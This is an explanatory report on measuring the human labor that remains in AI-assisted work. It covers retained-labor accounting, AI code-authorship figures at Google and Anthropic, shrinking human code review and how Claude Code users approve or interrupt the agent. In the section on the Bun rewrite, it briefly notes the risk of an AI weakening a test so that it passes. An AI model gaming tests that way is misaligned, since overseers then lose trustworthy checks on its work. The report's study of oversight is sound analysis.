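# Measuring the Human Labor That Remains in AI-Assisted Workflows

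## What it means for human labor to remain in a workflow

Artificial intelligence now does part of the work in many offices, call centers and warehouses, and people do the rest. The natural unit for studying this division is the workflow, which is the sequence of steps, by people or machines, that turns a request into a finished result. A workflow might turn a complaint into a refund, or a bug report into a repaired program. Some AI in these workflows only offers suggestions to a worker. Other AI systems, called agents, use tools to take actions toward a goal, such as looking up an order, issuing a payment or changing a file.

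The human labor that remains after such a change is hard to measure because "labor" can mean the hours people work, the decisions they make or the number of people on the payroll, and these can move in different directions. Firms also tend to publish what their software already records, such as the share of customer chats completed without any human involvement. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, argues that headcount can mask reorganized teams and shifted responsibilities, and that productivity estimates may omit how employees spend their time. It proposes that organizations record what their agents may recommend, decide or execute, where people review or override the agents, and what happens when a case is unfamiliar or the system fails.

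### The forms human work takes

A hypothetical travel insurer pays claims for lost and damaged luggage. A claims handler reads each claim, checks the policy, decides the amount and pays it. The insurer then introduces an AI agent that can do all of this for simple claims.

Handlers may still do the task itself for some customers, such as those who telephone. Somebody also has to choose the goals: which claims the agent may handle, how much it may pay, and whether the insurer would rather overpay a little than argue. This takes few hours but determines much of how claims are handled. Approving means giving the permission a payment needs before it can go out. Reviewing means checking whether the agent's work is right, either before the payment or weeks later on a sample. People also handle exceptions, the claims that the agent cannot settle and passes to them. Such a handover is called an escalation.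 Finally, people maintain the system by updating it when the policy wording changes, testing new versions and tracing the cause of bad payouts. If they work in the IT department or for a supplier, the claims department's timesheets won't include their hours.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the scale, an operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for support, an approver steps in only when the agent cannot get past an obstacle, and an observer watches an agent that makes all the decisions. The scale suits one user with one agent, but in a workflow a person's role can change from case to case. The insurer's handlers might be observers for a lost umbrella, approvers for anything above $500 and operators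 when a claim involves the police. The scale also leaves out the people who maintain the agent.

### Handing over a task and sharing it

In this field, automation means handing a task over to a machine, and augmentation means working on it with the machine. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) applies this distinction to records of how people use the company's Claude models, sorting conversations into five types. Directive conversations, in which the user gives an instruction such as "translate this document", count as automation, as do feedback loops, in which the user sends the work back with a correction. Task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation. The June edition's working definition of automation is that Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user (Anthropic, 2026).

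People can work through a task with AI or hand most of the same task over to it. In the June data, the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article runs to 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. Businesses that build Claude into their own software hand over more than people who chat with it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation in 77% of that business traffic and augmentation in 12%, compared with a nearly even split in the chat application. By February 2026, however, the automated share of the business traffic had fallen sharply.

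Neither label measures how many hours people work. A blog post generated from one prompt may need an hour of fact-checking that no log records, while 13 rounds of chat may take ten minutes. Firms also commonly mix the two within a workflow, and Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run.

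### Hours, decisions and headcount

Suppose an insurer's AI agent only drafts settlements, and a handler checks each draft against the file and makes the decision. Time per claim might drop from 30 minutes to 10, but the human share of decisions, which is the fraction of meaningful choices in the work that a person made, would barely change. If the agent made the decisions instead and the handlers spent the day clicking "confirm", the human share would disappear, even though payroll would stay the same.

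Headcount follows its own course, partly because firms adjust it slowly and partly because cheaper work can create demand for more of it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, set this out in a small identity. The labor a firm needs from one group of workers is

L = m × T / a

where T is the firm's total volume of software tasks, m is the share of them that falls to the group, and a is the number of tasks the group completes per unit of labor. An AI assistant that raises a will reduce L. But it may also raise T, because more projects become worth doing, and it may shift m from junior to senior staff. Employment records show only the net result.

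Their evidence comes from 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of programmers in the United States. All were customers of the code-hosting platform GitHub before its AI assistant, Copilot, went on sale to enterprises in January 2023. Firms adopted Copilot more readily when a scheduled contract review with GitHub came up. Because the review calendar predated Copilot, Raymond and Dillon could compare firms with early and late reviews almost as if the dates had been assigned at random. A year after the review, monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting for theirs. For the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, this implies a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring, though the margin of error includes no fall.

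Neither departures nor total technical headcount changed detectably. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% drop in hiring comes to about 16 people over a year, or 2% of the staff. A change that small is hard to see in headcount, but it would have been clear in vacancies for junior software engineers, where hiring fell by an estimated 40% or so at the same adopting firms.

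AI can also save time without shortening the working day. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard in which chatbot users put most of the time they saved into other work, and about 8% reported entirely new tasks from using AI. In the Singapore figures that Wu and colleagues cite, firms reported redesigned roles about three times as often as reduced headcount (18.9% against 6.2%).

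### Why completing 80% of cases does not remove 80% of the labor

The most common figure in company announcements is probably case coverage, the share of cases that AI completes without passing them to a person. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) shows why 80% coverage does not mean 80% less work. He writes about the reviews that large companies carry out before they buy or release software, but his accounting applies to any workflow that handles cases.

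The quantity to measure is the retained labor share, which is human time per case after adoption divided by human time per case before it. Suppose the insurer receives N claims a month, which used to take an average of h hours each, for a total of N × h hours. These claims can be divided into those the agent will pass to people and those it will complete.

- F is the share of the old hours that went into the claims still sent to people. Those claims used to take F × N × h hours, and the others (1 − F) × N × h.
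- M is the effort multiplier, the time a person now spends on an escalated claim divided by the time the same sort of claim took before. It is below 1 if the agent has already gathered the documents, and above 1 if the handler must first work out what the agent did and then placate the customer.
- V is the fraction of the former time that people still spend reviewing the claims the agent completes.

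People now spend F × M × N × h hours on the escalated claims and (1 − F) × V × N × h on checking the rest. Adding the two and dividing by the old total of N × h gives

**retained labor share = F × M + (1 − F) × V, plus upkeep**

Upkeep is the recurring human work of keeping the system running, as a fraction of the old hours. Canale adds a separate term for rework, the time people spend fixing errors that got through, and leaves one-time installation out of the sum. The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone measures the terms.

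The insurer in this example handles 1,000 claims a month, which took an average of 30 minutes each before it used the agent. The agent completes 80% of them. The other 20% are awkward claims that used to take an hour each, twice the average, so F is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The example uses illustrative values of 1.2 for M and 0.1 for V.

| | Claims a month | Minutes each, before | Hours, before | Minutes each, after | Hours, after |
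|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 200 | 60 | 200 | 72 | 240 |
| Completed by the agent | 800 | 22.5 | 300 | 2.25 | 30 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 16.2 | 270 |

The retained share is 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.54. Although 80% of cases are automated, more than half of the labor remains, not counting upkeep. Labor would fall by 80% only if handlers processed the awkward claims in half the former time, nobody reviewed the other claims, and the system needed no upkeep.

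Most of the gap comes from F, and F is larger than the share of escalated cases for a reason that will hold in many workplaces. In Canale's notation, with q for the share of cases sent to people, T for the time a case used to take and e(T) for the probability that a case of that length goes to a person,

F = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h

The covariance term is zero if the agent passes cases on without regard to their difficulty, and positive if longer cases are more likely to reach a person. A firm can estimate F before it installs anything by applying the planned routing rule to old cases with recorded times, but it cannot estimate M or V this way.

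Canale describes an invented organization with 140 full-time reviewers in which people keep 23% of the cases, which accounted for 47% of the old work. He holds this split fixed and varies only the effort per case, the rework and the upkeep. Under his four sets of assumptions, the work requires 44, 85, 89 and 169 full-time posts. The same coverage can therefore cut labor by about two-thirds or increase it by a fifth. Canale chose these numbers rather than measuring a workplace, but they show that coverage alone does not determine whether labor falls or rises.

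V is also easy to miscalculate. In the table, it is a tenth of the 22.5 minutes that the easy claims used to take. Taking a tenth of the overall 30-minute average instead would give three minutes of review per claim and a retained share of 0.56. The difference is small here but grows as the easy and hard cases diverge, so a review ratio is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

The discussion so far concerns labor per case. If the number of claims doubles, perhaps because claiming has become so easy, the handlers work 540 hours a month instead of the original 500. Total labor is then 8% higher, although labor per claim is still 46% lower. Both figures are correct, and a press release could use either. When demand falls, total hours fall too, and the drop can be mistaken for an effect of automation. Canale therefore calls for both the actual total and the hours that a comparable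 set of cases would need.

Unlike the other terms, much of upkeep does not grow with volume. In another of his invented examples, five reviews a month take 120 hours in total before automation and 174 after, largely because 66 hours of support are spread over so few cases. At 95 reviews a month, the same system has a ratio of labor after automation to labor before of 0.93. The same software could therefore increase labor in a small department and reduce it in a large one.

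Posts come in whole numbers, so saving hours does not always remove one. Under Canale's convention of 120 useful hours per person a month, the insurer's 500 hours require five handlers and its 270 hours require three. The insurer would have to save another 30 hours to need only two.

### Formal approval and substantive review

The 0.1 for review in the example comes to two minutes and fifteen seconds per claim, which is enough time to compare an amount with a policy limit but probably not enough to notice that a receipt is forged. A low V may mean that checking has become efficient or that it has stopped. The labor account does not show which, because an overpayment that nobody notices adds no repair hours. A fall in the retained share is therefore good news only if quality has held up.

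It matters whether people give formal approval or substantive review. Formal approval is a recorded yes from a person. Substantive review is done by someone with the time, knowledge and authority to find an error and stop it. Wu and colleagues also require that the reviewer have the necessary information, and they call approval without these things "ceremonial".

In Britain, the difference between substantive review and formal approval has legal consequences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one case study, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager reads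 the green candidates' answers properly but only glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The people who designed the scoring system don't count as involved in the decisions, because they did that work long before any particular candidate applied. The same manager can therefore review some cases substantively and only formally approve others, but a count of human sign-offs would show 100% for both.

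The clearest measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally examine before it joins the shared code. Across the 802 developers in the data, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without any reviewer comment doubled. The company's official measure of success, merged pull requests per engineer, did not capture these changes in review.

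It is less clear how much harm the decline in review did. Engineers had to undo changes at the same rate as before, so some of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary. He and colleagues point out that such measures cover only a short period and would miss defects that surface later. The total amount of reviewing may well have increased, too. If the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level over the same months that the share with a substantive review fell by nearly half, to 21%, then about two-thirds more pull requests received a substantive review than before. The amount of work would have increased even as the share fell, as in the example of the insurer whose claims doubled.

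Approval counts can mislead even when a person must consent to every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the individual permission requests they see but reject 39% of plans.

Software teams, call centers, warehouses and freight brokers measure remaining human labor differently, but the same three questions apply to each. The first is what the firm or the researchers counted, such as hours, cases, decisions, lines of code or people. The second is what they left out, such as a contractor's time, the upkeep of the system or the checking done after the log ends. The third is whether the series drifted gradually or went through a step change, a lasting jump in its level over a short period.

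## Who writes and who reads the code at Google and Anthropic

Software companies that want to show how much they use AI usually publish an AI authorship share, the fraction of new code that AI wrote. Google and Anthropic have the best-documented figures. At both companies, the share rose from a quarter or less to about three-quarters or more within 18 months. The share doesn't measure the rest of an engineer's job, including reading other people's code, and AI increases the amount of code to read.

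### Google's rise from 25% to 75%

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, 2024). The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* puts the share at around 30% in 2025, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that it reached 50% by that fall and 75% by April 2026.

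Pichai gave these percentages without the total amount of code, so they don't show whether Google's engineers write less code than before. If the total has stayed the same, engineers now write a third as many lines as in October 2024. If engineers still write as much as they did then, the total has tripled. The table shows both cases, with October 2024 set at 100.

| | AI share of new code | Human-written lines, if the total stayed level | Total lines, if human writing stayed level |
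|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 25% | 100 | 100 |
| Earlier in 2025 | 30% | 93 | 107 |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | 67 | 150 |
| April 2026 | 75% | 33 | 300 |

The rise was slow at first and then fast, but four rounded figures over 18 months can't show whether it came smoothly or in a few jumps.

The four figures also may not count the same thing. In 2024, Pichai spoke of code "generated by AI". On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that "coding agents" wrote about half of the code, as Computer Weekly reported in *Half of Google's software development now AI-generated*. Agents can write whole changes, but the early figure may also have included lines that an editor completed as an engineer typed. If it did and the later figure did not, agent-written code grew even faster than the series suggests.

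Neither executive explained how Google decides that AI wrote a line. *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), by Google engineers Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, had already defined AI's share for code completion. It divides the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they typed by hand, excluding copied and pasted text. By that method, AI accounted for about half of the characters in June 2024. Four months later Pichai said "more than a quarter", so the two figures were very likely calculated differently.

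Google does not seem to have published a newer share. Pichai's remarks in *Q2 2026 earnings call* contain none, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure on October 21. The next day, Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA*, reported Pichai as saying that the percentage was no longer relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality. The change is reasonable because the share is nearing its ceiling, but it ends the series of published figures.

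The replacement figures are harder to interpret. In 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October earnings call, Pichai said that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams delivered 35% more code with 30% fewer errors within weeks of receiving Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model. If the total number of errors fell by 30%, errors per line fell by almost half. If the error rate fell by 30%, the total fell by only about 5%, because there was more code. In a podcast interview that 龙 describes in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, Pichai said that Google had seen a steep inflection point after giving Argon to its developers. This is Google's most direct claim of a sudden change, but it covers only the first few weeks of a product that Google was selling.

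### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The numerator counts the lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude from its records. Those records have gaps, and the unattributed lines include auto-generated code and other material that nobody wrote by hand, so the remaining 20% or so is an upper limit on what people wrote. The gaps could also affect the start of the series. In the chatbot years, engineers copied short snippets from Claude into their text editors, and that code may look like code a person typed. If so, some of the jump after February 2025 came from AI-written code becoming easier to recognize.

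The choice of what to count caused a public dispute in 2025. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In the fall he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when the interviewer pressed him, said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research a little over seven months after the prediction, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Counting all code that was of any use, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring AI's share closer to 90%.

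So in the same month, one could defend a figure of 50% or near 90% for the same engineers. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish a number in a more formal document and specify what it included. The 2026 figure largely meets this request, and comes with a note that Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Redwood Research guessed that AI would write 90% of code, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic's stricter measure was "more than 80%", which is consistent with 90% but doesn't establish it.

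### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also publishes the figure that is missing at Google, the growth in total output. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The opening of the same document makes the comparison with 2021–2025, but 2024 is the cleaner baseline, because output had already begun to climb during 2025.)

With both numbers, one can estimate how much code people still write. If s is the AI share and R is output per engineer as a multiple of its old level, then

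human-written lines per engineer, relative to before = (1 − s) × R

If AI writes exactly 80% of the code, engineers would be writing 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024, or 60% more. The amount they write by hand falls below its 2024 level only when AI's share, s, exceeds 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%.

| AI share of merged lines | Human-written lines per engineer (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 |
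| 85% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.4 |

The calculation assumes that people wrote practically all the code in 2024, which is consistent with an AI share in the low single digits. It combines a company-wide share as of May with a typical engineer's output over a whole quarter. It also counts every unattributed line as human-written, which Anthropic says is wrong. If half of those lines came from other software, the result at 80% would be 0.8 instead of 1.6. Some of the 2024 code presumably came from such software too, which would raise the estimate slightly.

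Anthropic's engineers probably don't type 60% more code than before. The company describes them as directing Claude and reviewing its code "rather than typing it themselves", and one employee had not written any code for about five months. The true share of lines that people write is probably well below 20%. Still, the published numbers allow for either a rise or a fall in handwritten code, and the 80% figure alone does not show that a rise is possible.

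These figures don't measure useful work. Anthropic warns that lines of code reflect quantity over quality and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

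Redwood Research makes the same objection to the authorship share itself. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, although nine AI-written lines for each human one might suggest a tenfold gain. AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the share much more than it raises useful output. Staff at an AI company may also use its tools as much as they can to learn and test them, whether or not the tools save time.

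A reader of the post objected that engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a gain below fourfold would be surprising. This is a fair point if engineers examine the code as carefully as they did before. Even then, code can be good without being very valuable, and a lot of work has become worth doing only because it now takes less labor. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. Such fixes raise the share of code written by AI without replacing work that people were doing.

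Redwood Research thinks the AI share of merged lines is worth tracking, despite its objections to the metric. The share has some predictive value and is much easier to measure than the total speed-up. It is most useful for measuring remaining labor when a single company tracks it over time with a fixed definition and also publishes its total output.

### Two changes of slope in Anthropic's output

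The output series, which goes back further than the share, was level from 2021 through 2024 at a steady number of lines merged per engineer per day. The number began to rise in 2025, which Anthropic attributes to Claude starting to run code. Before that, Claude only suggested code, and an engineer had to copy, paste and test it. An agent that can run a program can read the error message and try again without an engineer having to relay code and errors after each attempt.

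In 2026 the line became steeper. Anthropic says this is because its models had begun to work on their own for longer. Earlier agents could write or edit files, while current ones can take on hours of work and hand parts of it to other agents. One engineer can leave several tasks running, so the engineer's attention limits output less.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly timing. Anthropic shows output by quarter and marks its model release dates, but it released so many models in 2025 and 2026 that almost any change in output would fall near a release. It also has no comparison group, such as the firms with later contract dates that Raymond and Dillon used to study hiring. Engineers may have changed their habits, or taken on projects that need more lines of code, at about the same time.

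By the definitions used here, these are changes in slope, not step changes, because output kept climbing rather than jumping to a new plateau. It doubled three times in roughly a year and a half, reaching eight times the 2024 level by mid-2026. But quarterly figures can hide short jumps. If each new model raised output by a third within two weeks, the chart would still look like a steep and fairly steady climb.

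### Who reads the code

Google's announcements all mention human review. Futurism quotes Pichai as saying in 2024 that engineers "reviewed and accepted" the code, and Ashkenazi said much the same more than a year later. By April 2026, Google was saying that engineers had approved it. All of these statements would be true if engineers studied every line, but the last would also be true if their approval were a formality and they only clicked a button. Google has not said how much time engineers spend on review in any of these statements.

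Suppose that in 2024 each engineer merged 100 lines a day, all written by hand, and one colleague read each line, so everyone wrote 100 lines and read 100. With Anthropic's figures of eight times the output and an 80% AI share, each engineer merges 800 lines a day, of which Claude wrote 640. To keep to the old standard, the engineer must read those 640 lines, because nobody has yet thought them through, and 800 lines from colleagues. Daily reading rises from 100 lines to 1,440.

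An engineer who used to spend one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours, a full working day, to review eight times as much at the same pace. If reviewing took more than an hour before, engineers have to read faster, read less, or leave part of the reading to software.

Anthropic says that human review has in fact become a bottleneck, and it refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a part that takes a fraction p of the total time becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

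1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times faster. Say that writing a change takes 70% of the work and reviewing it takes 30%. Even if writing became instantaneous, the whole process would be only 3.3 times faster as long as people reviewed at the old speed. An eightfold gain would require review to have been less than an eighth of the work, or to have become faster as well.

Anthropic has responded by having an automated version of Claude check proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. That is an improvement, since capable engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through. A reviewer that resembles the code's author may also miss some of the same mistakes.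 Anthropic does not report how many false alarms people would have to sort out, or what share of changes a person still reads closely.

Other companies have begun to measure that share. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, it fell by nearly half. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 61,000 public projects on GitHub. The agents worked quickly, but projects accepted their pull requests less often than people's. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had in the previous three years.

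*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests by people. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% needed no further changes, so the projects merged about 46% of all 567 exactly as submitted.

A careful reviewer may find nothing to fix, so an unchanged pull request may still have been read. The other 45% of merged requests, which somebody revised, are better evidence of human work, though the developer who prompted the agent may have made some of the revisions with its help. Both studies describe 2025, and the volume of code has grown enormously since then. Anthropic cites about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The number of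 people able to review them cannot have grown nearly as fast.

### A rewrite too large to read

The Bun project gives an idea of how much faster AI can write code than people can read it. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took one engineer supervising Claude 11 days, an average of some 48,600 lines a day.

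The usual benchmark for careful reading is much lower. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) analyzed 2,500 reviews at the networking company Cisco. Reviewers were best at finding defects when they read fewer than 300 lines an hour, and above 500 they missed a significant share. At 500 lines an hour, one day's output from the Bun rewrite would take 97 hours to read, and the whole rewrite would take about 134 eight-hour days. An engineer who did nothing else for the 11 days available would have read 8% of the code. Cohen's company sold code review software, so it had an interest in the subject, but even at ten times his upper rate, keeping up would have taken almost ten hours a day.

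The comparison is rough because 535,000 lines is the length of the original, and the Rust version may be longer or shorter. Colleagues could also have read parts of the rewrite later. But one person cannot have reviewed it line by line as it happened, so confidence in the result had to come mainly from tests.

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Tests are ideal for translating code from one programming language to another because the old program already gives the right answers. Without them, an engineer would have to read both versions side by side to see whether they behave alike. A large set of tests can check this within minutes, and again after every change.

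Tests do not replace all of the reading. They cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and they rarely show whether the code has a security hole or whether another engineer could understand it a year later. Someone must also check that the AI did not weaken a test to make it pass. The 11 days also exclude the time spent writing any tests that existed before the rewrite.

New features are harder to check this way because there is no old program to compare them with. A person has to decide what a feature should do before anyone can test it. Sumner's 48,600 lines a day is therefore closer to an upper bound than a normal rate. Some of Google's most impressive examples are also conversions of existing code. The company said in April 2026 that agents and developers had completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. In July, Pichai said that a Chrome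 browser team was on track to finish a two-year restructuring in three months.

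## Who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions

An engineer who no longer types code may still decide what a program should do and when it is good enough to use. Anthropic has measured how people divide such decisions with Claude Code, providing the most direct evidence so far on the human share. People made most of the choices about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

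### Sorting the decisions in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a session, a person writes a prompt, Claude takes a series of actions such as reading files, editing code and running commands, and the person replies with another prompt. To protect users' privacy, a classifier, not a researcher, read the individual transcripts. The classifier was a Claude model with instructions for sorting them.

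The classifier listed all the meaningful decisions in a session and separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

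Suppose an analyst at the luggage insurer asks Claude Code for a program that finds claims customers have submitted twice. After a few prompts the program runs, and the classifier lists nine decisions.

| Decision | Type | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a program that finds duplicate claims | Planning | Analyst |
| Call two claims duplicates if the customer and flight match | Planning | Analyst |
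| Send duplicates to a handler instead of rejecting them | Planning | Analyst |
| Leave out claims more than a year old | Planning | Claude |
| Write the program in Python | Execution | Analyst |
| Read the claims from last night's backup file | Execution | Claude |
| Ignore capital letters and accents when comparing names | Execution | Claude |
| Save the program in the "reports" folder | Execution | Claude |
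| Test it on 500 old claims | Execution | Claude |

The analyst made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to Anthropic's averages. The human share of all nine decisions is 44%, but that figure depends heavily on how finely the classifier divides the work. If it had also listed ten small coding choices that Claude made, the human share of execution would fall to 7% and the combined share to 21%, even though the analyst did the same things. The planning share would still be 75%, so Anthropic has good reason to report planning and execution separately.

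It can also be unclear who made a decision. Suppose Claude suggested leaving out the old claims and the analyst replied "fine". As Anthropic describes the method, each decision is credited to either the analyst or Claude, so the analyst's planning share is either 75% or 100%. The transcript doesn't show whether the analyst thought about the cutoff before replying. All decisions also count equally, although sending duplicates to a handler instead of rejecting them could affect hundreds of customers and the choice of folder affects almost nobody.

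### What users still contribute

A typical session has about four prompts, and Claude takes around 10 actions per prompt on average. It takes about eight when users make more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Experts handed over more work per prompt than novices did. Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions where the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 where it rated the user an expert. The experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a success as verified if the classifier judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

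This suggests that the few decisions people still make have a large effect on the result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript. The rating depends partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly may make the user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and had similar value, but that doesn't solve this problem.

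The 70% and 20% are averages over the whole seven months. The main text gives no monthly figures, and the averages alone can't show whether people gave up more decisions over time. During the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. If people keep more of the decisions in some kinds of work than in others, their share of decisions could have changed over those months without anyone changing their habits.

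### Less approving, more interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that more experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command, unless the user had told it not to. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval (full auto-approve) in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

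Experienced users also interrupted Claude more. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving actions one by one to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

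This is plausible, but the two kinds of supervision require very different numbers of human actions. With four turns of 10 actions each, a user who approves each action manually could face up to 40 requests per session, though fewer in practice because Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a file. A user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every three sessions. Describing the increase in interruptions, The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

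Some of the increase in interruptions may also occur because users no longer see permission requests. A user who sees a request can stop Claude by refusing it. Without requests, the main way to stop Claude is to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if users object to fewer actions overall. Settling this would require adding refusals and interruptions together for the same users.

Many interruptions had little to do with oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, leaving the user to make a planning decision from options Claude had written.

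The study compares new users with experienced ones rather than following the same people over time. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have quit long before reaching that number. The curve is smooth partly because it averages over many users. An individual's auto-approve setting is either on or off, but if thousands of people turn it on at different times, the average rises gradually.

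### The longest turns

The length of turns also shows how long people leave Claude to work alone. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic points out that this growth was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch, so users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed.

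After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If so, the measure can fall when the users or their tasks change, even if Claude has not become less capable.

Outside data look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records of Claude Code sessions at customers of the company, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length held at around 70–100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, that figure rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Since 90 minutes is within the old model's range, the release seems to have produced a temporary burst of long turns rather than a lasting increase, although Jellyfish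 Research presents the result as a new model extending how long agents can run.

A long turn can also consist mostly of waiting. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In its figures on supervision, people were active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of that gap follows from the difference in turn length, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 90-minute one.

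### Whether approval was already a formality

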